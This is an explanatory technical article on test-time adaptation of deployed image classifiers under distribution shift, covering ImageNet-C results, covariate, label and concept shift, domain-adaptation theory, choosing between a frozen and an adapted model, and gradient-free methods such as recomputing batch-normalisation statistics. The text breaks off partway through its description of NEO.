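# Test-time adaptation to shifted inputs: how deployed models are adjusted, and what it costs in memory, compute and data

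## What distribution shift is, and the possible responses to it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. It usually lowers the model's accuracy, sometimes severely. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, picks the right class for 76.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C consists of the same photographs, with the same correct answers, after software has added noise, blur, fog or other damage. ResNet-50's accuracy drops to about 18% at the highest level of damage, according to *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026).

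Test-time adaptation can recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting a deployed model with the unlabelled inputs it receives. In static robust design, developers instead build in robustness before release, through data, augmentation or the training objective, and then leave the model fixed. The baseline for any comparison is the frozen model, meaning the released model without any adaptation, such as the one whose 18% score is given above.

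Both percentages come from an old standard model. The *resnet50* reference page of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, lists 76.13% accuracy for the original weights and 80.86% for a newer set with the same architecture and a revised training recipe. Adaptation researchers have largely kept using the original weights, and Sreeram and colleagues give the usual reason, that this allows direct comparison with earlier work.

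### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital). Most imitate problems found in real photographs, such as Gaussian noise in low light, motion blur from quick camera movement, and compression artefacts from saving as a JPEG. Each corrupted image keeps its original label, so researchers can score a model exactly even if it adapts without labels. The benchmark is for testing only, because training a model on these corruptions would prevent researchers from using them to measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

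Accuracy averages 18% but varies widely between corruptions. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the frozen ResNet-50's error at the highest severity is 41.1% for changed brightness and 98.1% for impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image. The average error is 82.0%. *Back to the Source* (2022) reports nearly the same drop for its own copy of the model, from 76.6% accuracy to 18.7%.

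Accuracy falls much less under milder corruption. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports that the frozen model's accuracy is 39.2% across all five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich prefer another score, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, they divide the sum of the model's error rates at the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 averages 76.7% over the 15 ratios, so by this measure it makes roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors. The same weights can thus appear in the literature with an accuracy of 18% or 39%, or a corruption error of 77%. Work on adaptation mostly uses the highest severity, as *WISE-ATTA* (2026) still does.

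ImageNet-C is now less informative about current models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a large dataset of web images and easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such data may do well because its training set included similar distortions. On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, scores across their set of models had levelled off, while the same models differed widely on six new, deliberately artificial distortions. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet largely avoids this problem, so it remains useful for comparing adaptation methods, but its results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a 2026 model would lose under shift or regain through adaptation.

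### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label. The source distribution P gives the probability of each pair of x and y in the training data, and the target distribution Q gives the probability of each pair in the data the deployed model receives. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) derives the common kinds of shift by writing the joint probability P(x, y) as either P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x.

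Under covariate shift the inputs change while the correct label for a given input stays the same:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example of covariate shift in which a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. ImageNet-C is another example of covariate shift.

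Under label shift the classes become more or less common, while the inputs within each class look the same:

P(y) ≠ Q(y), P(x | y) = Q(x | y)

The standard example is a disease that spreads through a population. Its symptoms stay the same as it becomes more common, but the probability that a patient with those symptoms has the disease rises. Suppose one patient in ten had the disease in the training data and three in ten have it now. If the correct probability for a scan was 50% before, it is about 79% now, because the prior odds of disease have risen from 1:9 to 3:7. A frozen model that still outputs 50% underestimates the risk, even though it detects the signs of disease as well as before.

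Concept shift changes the meaning of the labels. In its pure form the inputs stay as they were:

P(x) = Q(x), P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x)

Names for soft drinks are a harmless example of concept shift. Americans use different words for the same drink in different regions, so a translation system that is right in one region is wrong in another. The inputs need not change, so unlabelled inputs may give no sign of the shift.

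Real shifts often mix these kinds. For example, a hospital might install a new scanner in the same year that it starts receiving sicker patients. The scanner changes how both healthy and diseased tissue look, so P(x | y) changes and the label-shift formula fails. The covariate-shift formula also fails, because the higher rate of disease changes the probability that a given image shows disease, P(y | x).

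A change of scanner alone can make a breast-cancer detector less accurate. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) used images from one make of scanner to set a detector's decision threshold at the point where sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images cleared). On one unseen scanner, the detector still ranked images well, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, and Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295. Mapping the new scores onto the old score distribution, without using any labels, raised the index to 0.651. On two other unseen scanners, the correction left the index almost unchanged.

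This correction assumes that the disease is about as common as before. In the hospital with sicker patients, it would pull the scores back towards the old proportion of positives, and some genuine cases would fall below the threshold. It is also hard to tell from the scores which situation applies. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out that a new scanner and a changed disease rate can shift a model's outputs in similar ways, and that the wrong remedy can do serious harm.

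Such mixtures occur in practice. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) compares three sources of mammograms. In Duke University's test set, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. Hospitals may also grade the same image differently, which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) call annotation shift, a form of concept shift, in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They see no clear solution without assumptions about how the grading differs, so someone may have to relabel the images.

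### How a network predicts and learns

Adaptation methods differ mainly in which parts of a neural network's computation they repeat or change. A network processes its inputs in groups, or batches, of perhaps 64 images. In the forward pass each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, and the last layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns these scores into class probabilities:

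p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k))

s(c) is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes k. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. A frozen model needs only the forward pass.

Learning also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers. It yields the gradient, which tells for each weight how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. A gradient step then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

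θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

In this formula θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The device has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass reuses them. In ordinary training the loss compares predictions with correct labels. A deployed model has no labels, so its loss can depend only on the inputs and on its own outputs.

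Many methods focus on normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network within a steady range. Such a layer subtracts a mean μ from each value a and divides by a standard deviation σ, giving z = (a − μ)/σ. It then outputs γz + β, where the scale γ and offset β were learned in training. A frozen ResNet-50 uses μ and σ from the source data. If fog lowers the contrast of every new image, they no longer match the layer's inputs, and the next layer receives values in a range that was rare in training.

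*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced an adaptation method that many later papers use for comparison. In each normalization layer, the method estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ afresh from each batch during the forward pass. It then updates the scale γ and shift β, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights, by a gradient step.

### Six responses, by the data they need

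A developer's choice of response depends first on which data are available and when. The table extends similar comparisons by Wang and colleagues and in *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

| Response | Source data needed | Target data needed | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static robust design | Labelled, during training | None | Before release only |
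| Domain adaptation | Labelled, together with the target data | Unlabelled, collected in advance | Before use on the target |
| Source-free adaptation | None beyond the trained model | Unlabelled, a whole collected set | After training, before it predicts on that set |
| Test-time training | Labelled, during training only, with a second, label-free task | Unlabelled, as inputs arrive | During use |
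| Test-time adaptation | None beyond the trained model | Unlabelled, as inputs arrive | During use |
| Retraining with new labels | None if the old weights serve as a start | Labelled | Once people have supplied labels |

Domain adaptation requires the most data at one time, because the developer must hold the original training set (the source data) and examples from the new environment together. Privacy rules, bandwidth or commercial secrecy may prevent this. Having the source data can greatly reduce error. When Wang and colleagues moved a digit classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent, which doesn't use source data, raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a domain-adaptation method with access to the source data reduced it to 38.7%. In the opposite, easier direction, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in a single pass.

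Test-time training is a special case of test-time adaptation in which the developer prepares the model in advance, usually by also training it on a second task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. After deployment, the model can keep training on that task using new inputs. This method requires control over the original training, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use it. Wang and colleagues use "fully test-time adaptation" for methods that work on any suitable finished model.

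Papers also differ on whether source-free adaptation counts as test-time adaptation. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count it as one form of test-time adaptation, while Xiao and Snoek treat it as a separate stage between training and use.

Collecting new labels is the most direct response to distribution shift, but often the slowest. If the task itself has changed, *Dive into Deep Learning* says that little is likely to work better than collecting labels and training from scratch. For gradual change, it recommends continuing to train the existing weights for a few steps. Active test-time adaptation is a middle course in which a person labels a small number of the inputs the system receives. *WISE-ATTA* studies when the system should request these labels.

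### Adapting once, online, or afresh for each input

Methods that use the same unlabelled inputs can still differ in how long an adjustment lasts. A developer who has already collected all the inputs can adapt the model once, making several passes over them before making any predictions. In online adaptation, the inputs arrive as a stream of batches. The model must predict on each batch before the next arrives, it processes each batch only once, and its adjustments carry over to later batches. By default, Tent updates its scales and offsets after predicting, so a gradient step on one batch affects predictions only from the next batch onwards.

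Adapting once on the whole set generally gives better results than adapting online, because even the first prediction benefits from all the data. With Tent the difference is small, with an average ImageNet-C error of 42.3%, against 44.0% online. *Memory-Efficient Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports larger gaps in tasks where some classes may occur in only one of the two domains, about 5 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. But it compares different methods, so the Tent figures better isolate the effect of adapting on the whole set rather than online.

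A system can also adapt to each input separately and then return to its original weights. Mistakes on one input then cannot affect the next, and the order of the inputs does not matter, but the model learns nothing from earlier inputs. One such method, MEMO, adjusts the weights using several altered copies of a single image. In *Back to the Source*, MEMO raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.7% to 24.7%. The paper's own method, which repairs the image and leaves the weights alone, reached 29.7%. Online Tent reached 42.7% in Alfarra and colleagues' tests with no time limit. Those tests suited Tent because each stream contained only one type of corruption and the model returned to its original weights before the next type. Both papers call their procedure "episodic", but an episode is a single image in *Back to the Source* and a whole stream of one corruption type in Alfarra and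 colleagues' tests.

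## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

The inputs a deployed model receives carry information about Q(x), the distribution they are drawn from. They come without correct labels, so they do not directly reveal Q(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Every method of test-time adaptation therefore relies on an assumption that links Q(x) to Q(y | x).

Most of the theory about such assumptions concerns domain adaptation, where the learner also has the labelled source data. That learner could train the model and then run any test-time method on it, so anything it cannot do is also impossible for test-time adaptation.

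### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error for problems with two classes. Let H be the set of models under consideration, for example every setting of one network's weights. Let h be a model from that set, and let R(h, P) and R(h, Q) be its error rates on the source and target distributions. Then

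R(h, Q) ≤ R(h, P) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

The distance d(P, Q) depends only on the inputs. Two models in H may disagree on different shares of the source and target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one model in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which the two models disagree. That share is at most ½d larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors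 of h*.

A developer with unlabelled inputs from both distributions can estimate a simpler version of the distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate is 2(1 − e), where e is the sum of the classifier's error rates on source inputs and on target inputs. It ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 1), to 2, when it makes no errors. A test-time method without stored source inputs cannot compute this estimate. At best, it can compare new inputs with summaries that came with the model, such as the means and standard deviations in its normalisation layers.

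Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source model. In their own experiments, which sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. That assumption came from knowledge of language, not from the unlabelled reviews. The experiments also showed that the bound can be loose. With clothing reviews as the target and reviews of books or DVDs as the source, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The distance still tracked the loss of accuracy from one product type to another, so it is more useful for ranking shifts than for predicting an error rate.

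Adaptation can reduce the distance term. If we treat the later layers of a network as h, the inputs in the bound are the features that reach those layers. Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation in a normalisation layer makes the target features more similar to the source features. But changing the features also changes λ, and can increase it.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which perfect alignment makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A model that answers 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, is right on both, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the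 distance between them is 0. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. λ rises to 1, and a model with no source errors is wrong on every target input.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment makes some errors unavoidable when the classes become more or less common. In a simple version of the argument, 10% of patients in the source and 30% in the target have the disease from the earlier example. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, any model that uses them flags the same share of patients in both. That share differs from the two true rates by a total of at least 20 percentage points, so the two error rates add up to at least that much. Without alignment, a good model might have made almost no errors on either.

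### Importance weighting

An older approach leaves the features alone and changes how much each training example counts. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

The method works because the average loss on the target is a sum over inputs of the loss at x times Q(x), the probability of x in the target, and Q(x) equals the source probability P(x) times the weight w(x). Averaging the weighted loss over source examples therefore gives the target loss, provided the correct label for a given input has not changed.

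Suppose 90% of a traffic camera's training images show daylight and 10% show night, but 40% of the images it takes in use show night. Each night image in the training set gets a weight of 4 and each daylight image a weight of 0.67. If the model is wrong on 2% of daylight images and 20% of night images, its ordinary source error is 3.8%. Its weighted source error is 9.2%, which is also its error in use. The developer can calculate this error without labelling any new images, and can retrain the model to reduce it.

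The method needs source data twice, first to estimate P(x) from source inputs and then to apply the weights to labelled source examples. Neither step is possible if the training set is unavailable after deployment. Weighting also cannot help with inputs that never occurred in training, because P(x) is then 0 and there are no source examples to weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general proposition that if a set of inputs has probability zero in the source, two target problems can agree on all the source data and still have different labels on that set. Heavily noisy photographs come close to this case when all the training images were clean.

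Even with source data, weighting does not always help. Shimodaira found that when no setting of the model's parameters matches the true relation between x and y, the best weight, given enough data, is the ratio of target to source input density. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve can follow it closely in only one region, and the weights determine which. If some setting does match the true relation, equal weights are best given enough data. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between equal weights and the ratio.

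### What no algorithm can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that no algorithm can be sure to do well when the distance or λ is large. The bound alone does not establish this, because it is only an upper limit on error. A small distance between the input distributions and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed. If only one of them is small, learning can fail even under covariate shift. For any algorithm and any sample size, there is then a target problem on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

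The proof for a small distance uses points on a line. Source inputs lie at odd-numbered positions and all have label 0, while target inputs lie at the even-numbered positions between them. With 1,000 points of each kind, the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the distance is close to zero for models that split the line at one place. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no input occurs in both sets. The learner sees the same data whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. Each prediction on a target input is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the learner's error rates under the two add up to 100%.

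Two examples in the same work show that importance weighting can either help or hurt when λ is small but the distance is large. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They have label 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where they have label 0. A model that answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it does best on the source with a cut-off of 0.7. The target inputs all lie above 0.9. Weighting discards the source examples below 0.9 and fits the rest, which all have label 1, so the cut-off moves to 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are also 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. The second case breaks the covariate-shift assumption, but the proof of the theorem avoids this by interleaving source and target points in the top tenth of the line, as in the odd-and-even example.

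These theorems are consistent with Tent's gains on ImageNet-C, but they imply that the gains depend on the adjusted features of blurred and noisy photographs still corresponding to the right classes. Researchers know that they do because the benchmark has labels, whereas a developer with only unlabelled inputs from a new kind of shift has to assume it.

The theorems describe the worst case, which may be rare. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) identifies settings in which unlabelled target inputs provably help and can make up most of the data a learner needs. But the total amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related.

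*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over the tasks a learner might face. It assumes covariate shift and a learner that knows how common each kind of task is. Difficulty then depends on how uncertain the target labels remain after the learner has used all its data, and this uncertainty provably sets a minimum error for any learner. In the odd-and-even example, if both labellings are equally common, every learner is wrong half the time on average. If one labelling occurs in 99 tasks out of 100, a learner that always chooses it has an average error of 1%. The average case is closer to practice, where shifts tend to resemble earlier ones, but the 99-to-1 ratio must come from past experience with labels.

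### Choosing between the frozen model and an adapted one

Someone running a deployed model may need to know only whether adapting it would beat leaving it alone, not its error rate. *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) studies this narrower decision. A selector uses evidence from the unlabelled inputs, such as the model's average confidence, to pick one action from a fixed list that includes keeping the frozen model. The paper defines a "world" as a target distribution together with the way inputs arrive, including batch size and order.

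Their two-world theorem concerns two worlds that produce exactly the same distribution of evidence but have different best actions. If the worlds are equally likely, every selector that relies on this evidence picks the wrong action at least half the time on average. The authors' example has three possible inputs, which are equally common in both worlds:

| Input | Share of inputs | Frozen model's answer | Adapted model's answer | Chance of label 1, world A | Chance of label 1, world B |
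|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| x₂ | 25% | 0 | 1 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| x₃ | 30% | 0 | 0 | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In world A, the frozen model's error rate is 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.675 + 0.30 × 0.1875 = 0.5625, and the adapted model's is 0.2500. In world B, the frozen model's error rate is 0.2100 and the adapted model's is 0.5275. Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not help in choosing between the models, because the inputs have the same distribution in both worlds. Choosing the wrong model lowers accuracy by at least 31 percentage points. Averaged over the two worlds, any method that chooses from unlabelled inputs alone is therefore at least 15.6 points less accurate than choosing with knowledge of which world it is.

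In practice, the two worlds rarely give exactly equal evidence, but a second result covers evidence that is only similar. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds, where an event is anything that can be observed in the evidence. Any selector picks the wrong action with probability at least (1 − TV)/2. If no event's probability differs by more than 20 percentage points, the probability of a wrong choice is at least 40%.

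Jhawar and Wang acknowledge that these results rest on a classical statistical argument. They also give the positive counterpart, that a selector can always choose correctly if all the worlds that fit the evidence share at least one best action, even if it cannot tell those worlds apart or calculate the error rate in any of them.

How to adapt is similarly ambiguous, because many different changes to a network's weights can make its predictions more confident, but only some make it more accurate. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) addresses this by maintaining several differently adapted versions of the model at once. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies a separate limit, which is how quickly a model can recover after a shift.

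### When recentring helps and when it backfires

Jhawar and Wang then work out one case in which the answer depends on the size of the shift and the number of inputs. Each input is a single number. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with means −μ and +μ and standard deviation σ. The frozen model puts its threshold at 0. In use, every input shifts by the same amount δ, so the best threshold is δ. Recentring means averaging a batch of n unlabelled inputs and using that average as the new threshold. (Some practical methods recentre a network's internal features, but the authors use this version only to study the trade-off.)

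The frozen model's error rate is

½[Φ(−(μ + δ)/σ) + Φ((δ − μ)/σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It grows with the size of the shift. Recentring removes the shift but adds random error, because the average of a small batch is rarely exactly δ. That random error is the same whatever the shift. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the authors' formulas give these error rates:

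| Shift δ | Frozen threshold | Recentred on 16 inputs | Recentred on 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |

For every batch size there is exactly one critical shift. Below it the frozen model is better, and above it recentring is better. For large batches the critical shift is approximately

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

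With the values above, the smallest shift worth correcting is 2.24/√n, or 0.56 for 16 inputs and 0.28 for 64. Halving it takes four times as many inputs.

Most of the random error comes from the mix of classes in the batch. The variance of a single input is μ² + σ² = 5, of which 4 comes from the gap between the classes and 1 from the spread within each class. A batch of 16 that happens to contain ten positives and six negatives has a higher average even if nothing has shifted, so recentring moves the threshold.

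Under label shift this error becomes systematic. Suppose that neither class has moved but 75% of the inputs are now positive. The average input is then μ(2π − 1) = 1, where π is the share of positives, so recentring moves the threshold up to 1. The best threshold is

(σ²/2μ) log((1 − π)/π)

which is about −0.27. It lies below 0 because an ambiguous input is now more likely to be positive. Recentring moves the threshold in the opposite direction. The frozen threshold still has an error rate of 2.3% and the best one would reach 1.9%, but the recentred one has 11.9%. Collecting more inputs does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise.

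A true shift of δ = 1 with balanced classes also gives an average input of 1, but in that case recentring on a very large batch reduces the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. A selector that uses only the average therefore cannot tell whether recentring will help or do harm. The hospital with both a new scanner and sicker patients presents the same difficulty. In this simple model, more detailed evidence would distinguish the two cases. After a true shift, the inputs cluster equally around −1 and 3, while after label shift they still cluster around −2 and 2, with three times as many in the upper cluster. The paper stresses that its result concerns only the average and that the two full distributions differ.

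### The same images in a different order

The order in which inputs arrive also matters. If all the positives come first, the batch average is near +2, which puts the threshold in the middle of the positive class and misclassifies half of it. The frozen model is unaffected because it classifies each input separately.

Jhawar and Wang tested how often order changes the best action on standard benchmarks. They built 675 worlds from CIFAR-100-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to small photographs in 100 classes. The worlds combined 15 corruptions, three severities, five ways of delivering the images and three random seeds. In each world they ran the frozen model, Tent, two later adaptation methods called DeYO and ROID, and test-time normalisation, which only re-estimates the means and standard deviations. They then used the labels to find which did best. The frozen model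 won in 339 worlds, ROID in 277, Tent in 34 and DeYO in 25. Some of the delivery schemes were deliberately difficult, so the frozen model's 50% share of wins does not estimate how often adaptation fails in ordinary use.

The main test compared pairs of worlds with exactly the same images, one in random order and the other arranged so that neighbouring images were related. The best action differed between the two in 157 of 270 pairs. On DomainNet-126, which has more natural shifts, between photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, it differed in 33 of 36 pairs. The frozen model was best in all 36 worlds with related neighbours, while ROID was best in most of the randomly ordered ones.

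Any summary that ignores order is the same for both members of a pair. MORPHEUS, an existing selector that uses such summaries, never changed its choice in the 82 CIFAR-100-C pairs classed as strong reversals. A selector that also tracked how the frozen model's outputs varied along the stream changed its choice in 92.7% of them. Over all 675 worlds, the order-aware selector's average error was 0.31 percentage points above that of the best action, compared with 1.17 for the better version of MORPHEUS and 4.98 for never adapting.

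A few numbers can hold the useful information about the order of inputs. On DomainNet-126, it fit in 11 numbers, which record how the frozen model's confidence, predicted classes and similar outputs change from one window of 32 images to the next. A selector using these numbers came within 0.03 points of the best action on average. A selector using a much richer summary that ignored order was 1.93 points away, no better than never adapting.

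The advantage disappeared when the CIFAR-100-C streams were put together at random instead of in pairs that differed only in order. MORPHEUS was then 0.21 points from the best action, and the order-aware selector was 0.34 points from it. Tracking order helps only if order separates the worlds in which adaptation works from those in which it fails. Batch size can matter too, since reducing it from 200 images to 20 changed the best action half the time in a subset of the CIFAR-100-C worlds.

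The paper lists further limits. Its theory covers a fixed list of actions and a one-dimensional model, and its experiments use mainly one family of networks. DomainNet-126 was an easy test because related neighbours always favoured the frozen model. The selectors also learned from other corruptions or other pairs of image styles for which labels had already revealed the best action, and a newly deployed system may lack such examples. Holding out every world whose source was clip art raised the order-aware selector's average distance from the best action to 1.17 points, compared with 2.52 for never adapting.

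## Adapting without gradients

Some adaptation methods leave all learned weights unchanged and need no backward pass. They correct the statistics in the normalisation layers, the features that reach the classifier, the stored examples that represent each class, or the output probabilities. Tent also corrects normalisation statistics, but it is a weight-adaptation method because it updates the layers' scales γ and offsets β.

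Because the weights stay fixed, deleting the correction restores the original model exactly. The approach also suits hardware that cannot train. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, point out that developers often round weights to 8-bit numbers before release, which blocks useful gradients, and that some specialised chips have the weights built in. However, keeping the weights fixed narrows the range of possible corrections.

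### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

ResNet-50 and most other convolutional networks use batch normalisation. Each layer outputs a set of channels, each a grid of values showing how strongly one pattern occurs at each position in the image. During training, the normalisation layer normalises each channel using its mean and variance in the current batch, and keeps a running average of both. The frozen model uses these running averages for every input.

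Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recompute the statistics from the incoming batch instead. For one channel, n images and a grid of H × W positions,

μₜ = Σa / (nHW), σₜ² = Σ(a − μₜ)² / (nHW)

where the sums run over all images and positions. The layer normalises with these values and applies γ and β unchanged. The next layer then computes its own statistics from the corrected values, so one forward pass updates the whole network.

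Small batches give unreliable estimates. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* therefore mixes them with the stored source statistics μₛ and σₛ²:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

N acts as the number of imaginary source images added to the batch. At N = 0 the layer uses only the batch statistics, and a very large N gives the frozen model. The paper recommends an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

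Suppose a channel had mean 2 and variance 4 in training, and fog lowers both to 1. A value of 2 is one standard deviation above average for a foggy image, but the frozen layer normalizes it to (2 − 2)/2 = 0, as if it were average. Using the batch statistics alone would give 1. Mixing the training and batch statistics with N = 8 and eight foggy images gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.5, so the value becomes 0.32. With 56 foggy images, it becomes 0.75.

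Across all five severities of ImageNet-C, this correction raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight, and to 50.7% with statistics from all 50,000 images of each corruption. Without the source statistics, matching the frozen model took about eight images, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. Nado and colleagues also stored the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which reduced accuracy only slightly. An image's prediction then no longer depends on the other images in its batch.

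Recomputing the statistics helps only if the inputs share a shift that the stored statistics do not already cover. In the 2020 experiments, it reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9% when corruptions and severities were shuffled together. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected much as the original was, Nado and colleagues found that recomputation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics still suited these photographs, and the batch gave a noisier estimate of them.

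Large-scale pre-training can also remove the benefit. For a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, recomputation lowered the mean corruption error only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and for a larger version it raised the error from 45.7% to 47.3%.

### One image, one class, or no batch normalisation

A single image still supplies H × W values per channel, but that is only 49 values in the last stage of ResNet-50, all from one scene. With N = 16, adapting to one image at a time lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%, about a third of the improvement possible with many images.

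*LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adapts to one image at a time. It mixes the image's statistics with the source statistics in a fixed proportion, then measures how far the mixture lies from the source. The greater the distance, the further it moves the statistics back towards the source values. It discards the correction after each prediction. On ImageNet-C images whose corruption changed abruptly, LeanTTA raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 34.1% to 37.1%, while Tent fell to 0.1% when it received one image at a time. With batches of 64 and gradual changes, however, Tent reached 45.4% and LeanTTA stayed at 37.1%, because it keeps nothing from earlier images.

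A batch that contains only one class causes a different problem. For example, a channel that responds to stripes might have a mean of 0 on the source data and 3 on zebras. If every image in the batch shows a zebra, recomputing the mean shifts the channel's average from 3 to 0, so the next layer's input no longer shows that these images are unusually striped. Mixing in source statistics weakens the effect, but a larger batch of zebras does not. The recentred threshold misclassified half the positives for the same reason when they all arrived together.

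Vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence of vectors, have no batch statistics to recompute. They use layer normalisation, which calculates a mean and variance from each input's own features during both training and use. Networks that normalise each input separately are still affected by shift. A ResNet-50 trained with group normalisation, which also works this way, had a mean corruption error of 72.4%, compared with 76.7% for the batch-normalised model with frozen statistics and 62.2% for that same model after recomputation. In networks without batch statistics, a method has to correct the shift in some other part of the model or its input.

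### NEO: recentring the final features

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, correct it just before the last layer. Let h(x) be the feature vector that the network computes for input x, and let the last layer turn that vector into class scores. NEO keeps one extra vector, m, which starts at zero. For the i-th batch it does the following:

1. Compute the features h(x) of every input in the batch.
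2. Update the running mean: m ← ((i − 1)/i) · m + (1/i) · (mean of the batch's features).
3. Subtract m from each feature vector and pass the result to the last layer.

The method has no learning rate or other setting to choose. A variant for changing conditions replaces the running mean with a moving average that gives recent batches more weight, which adds one setting.

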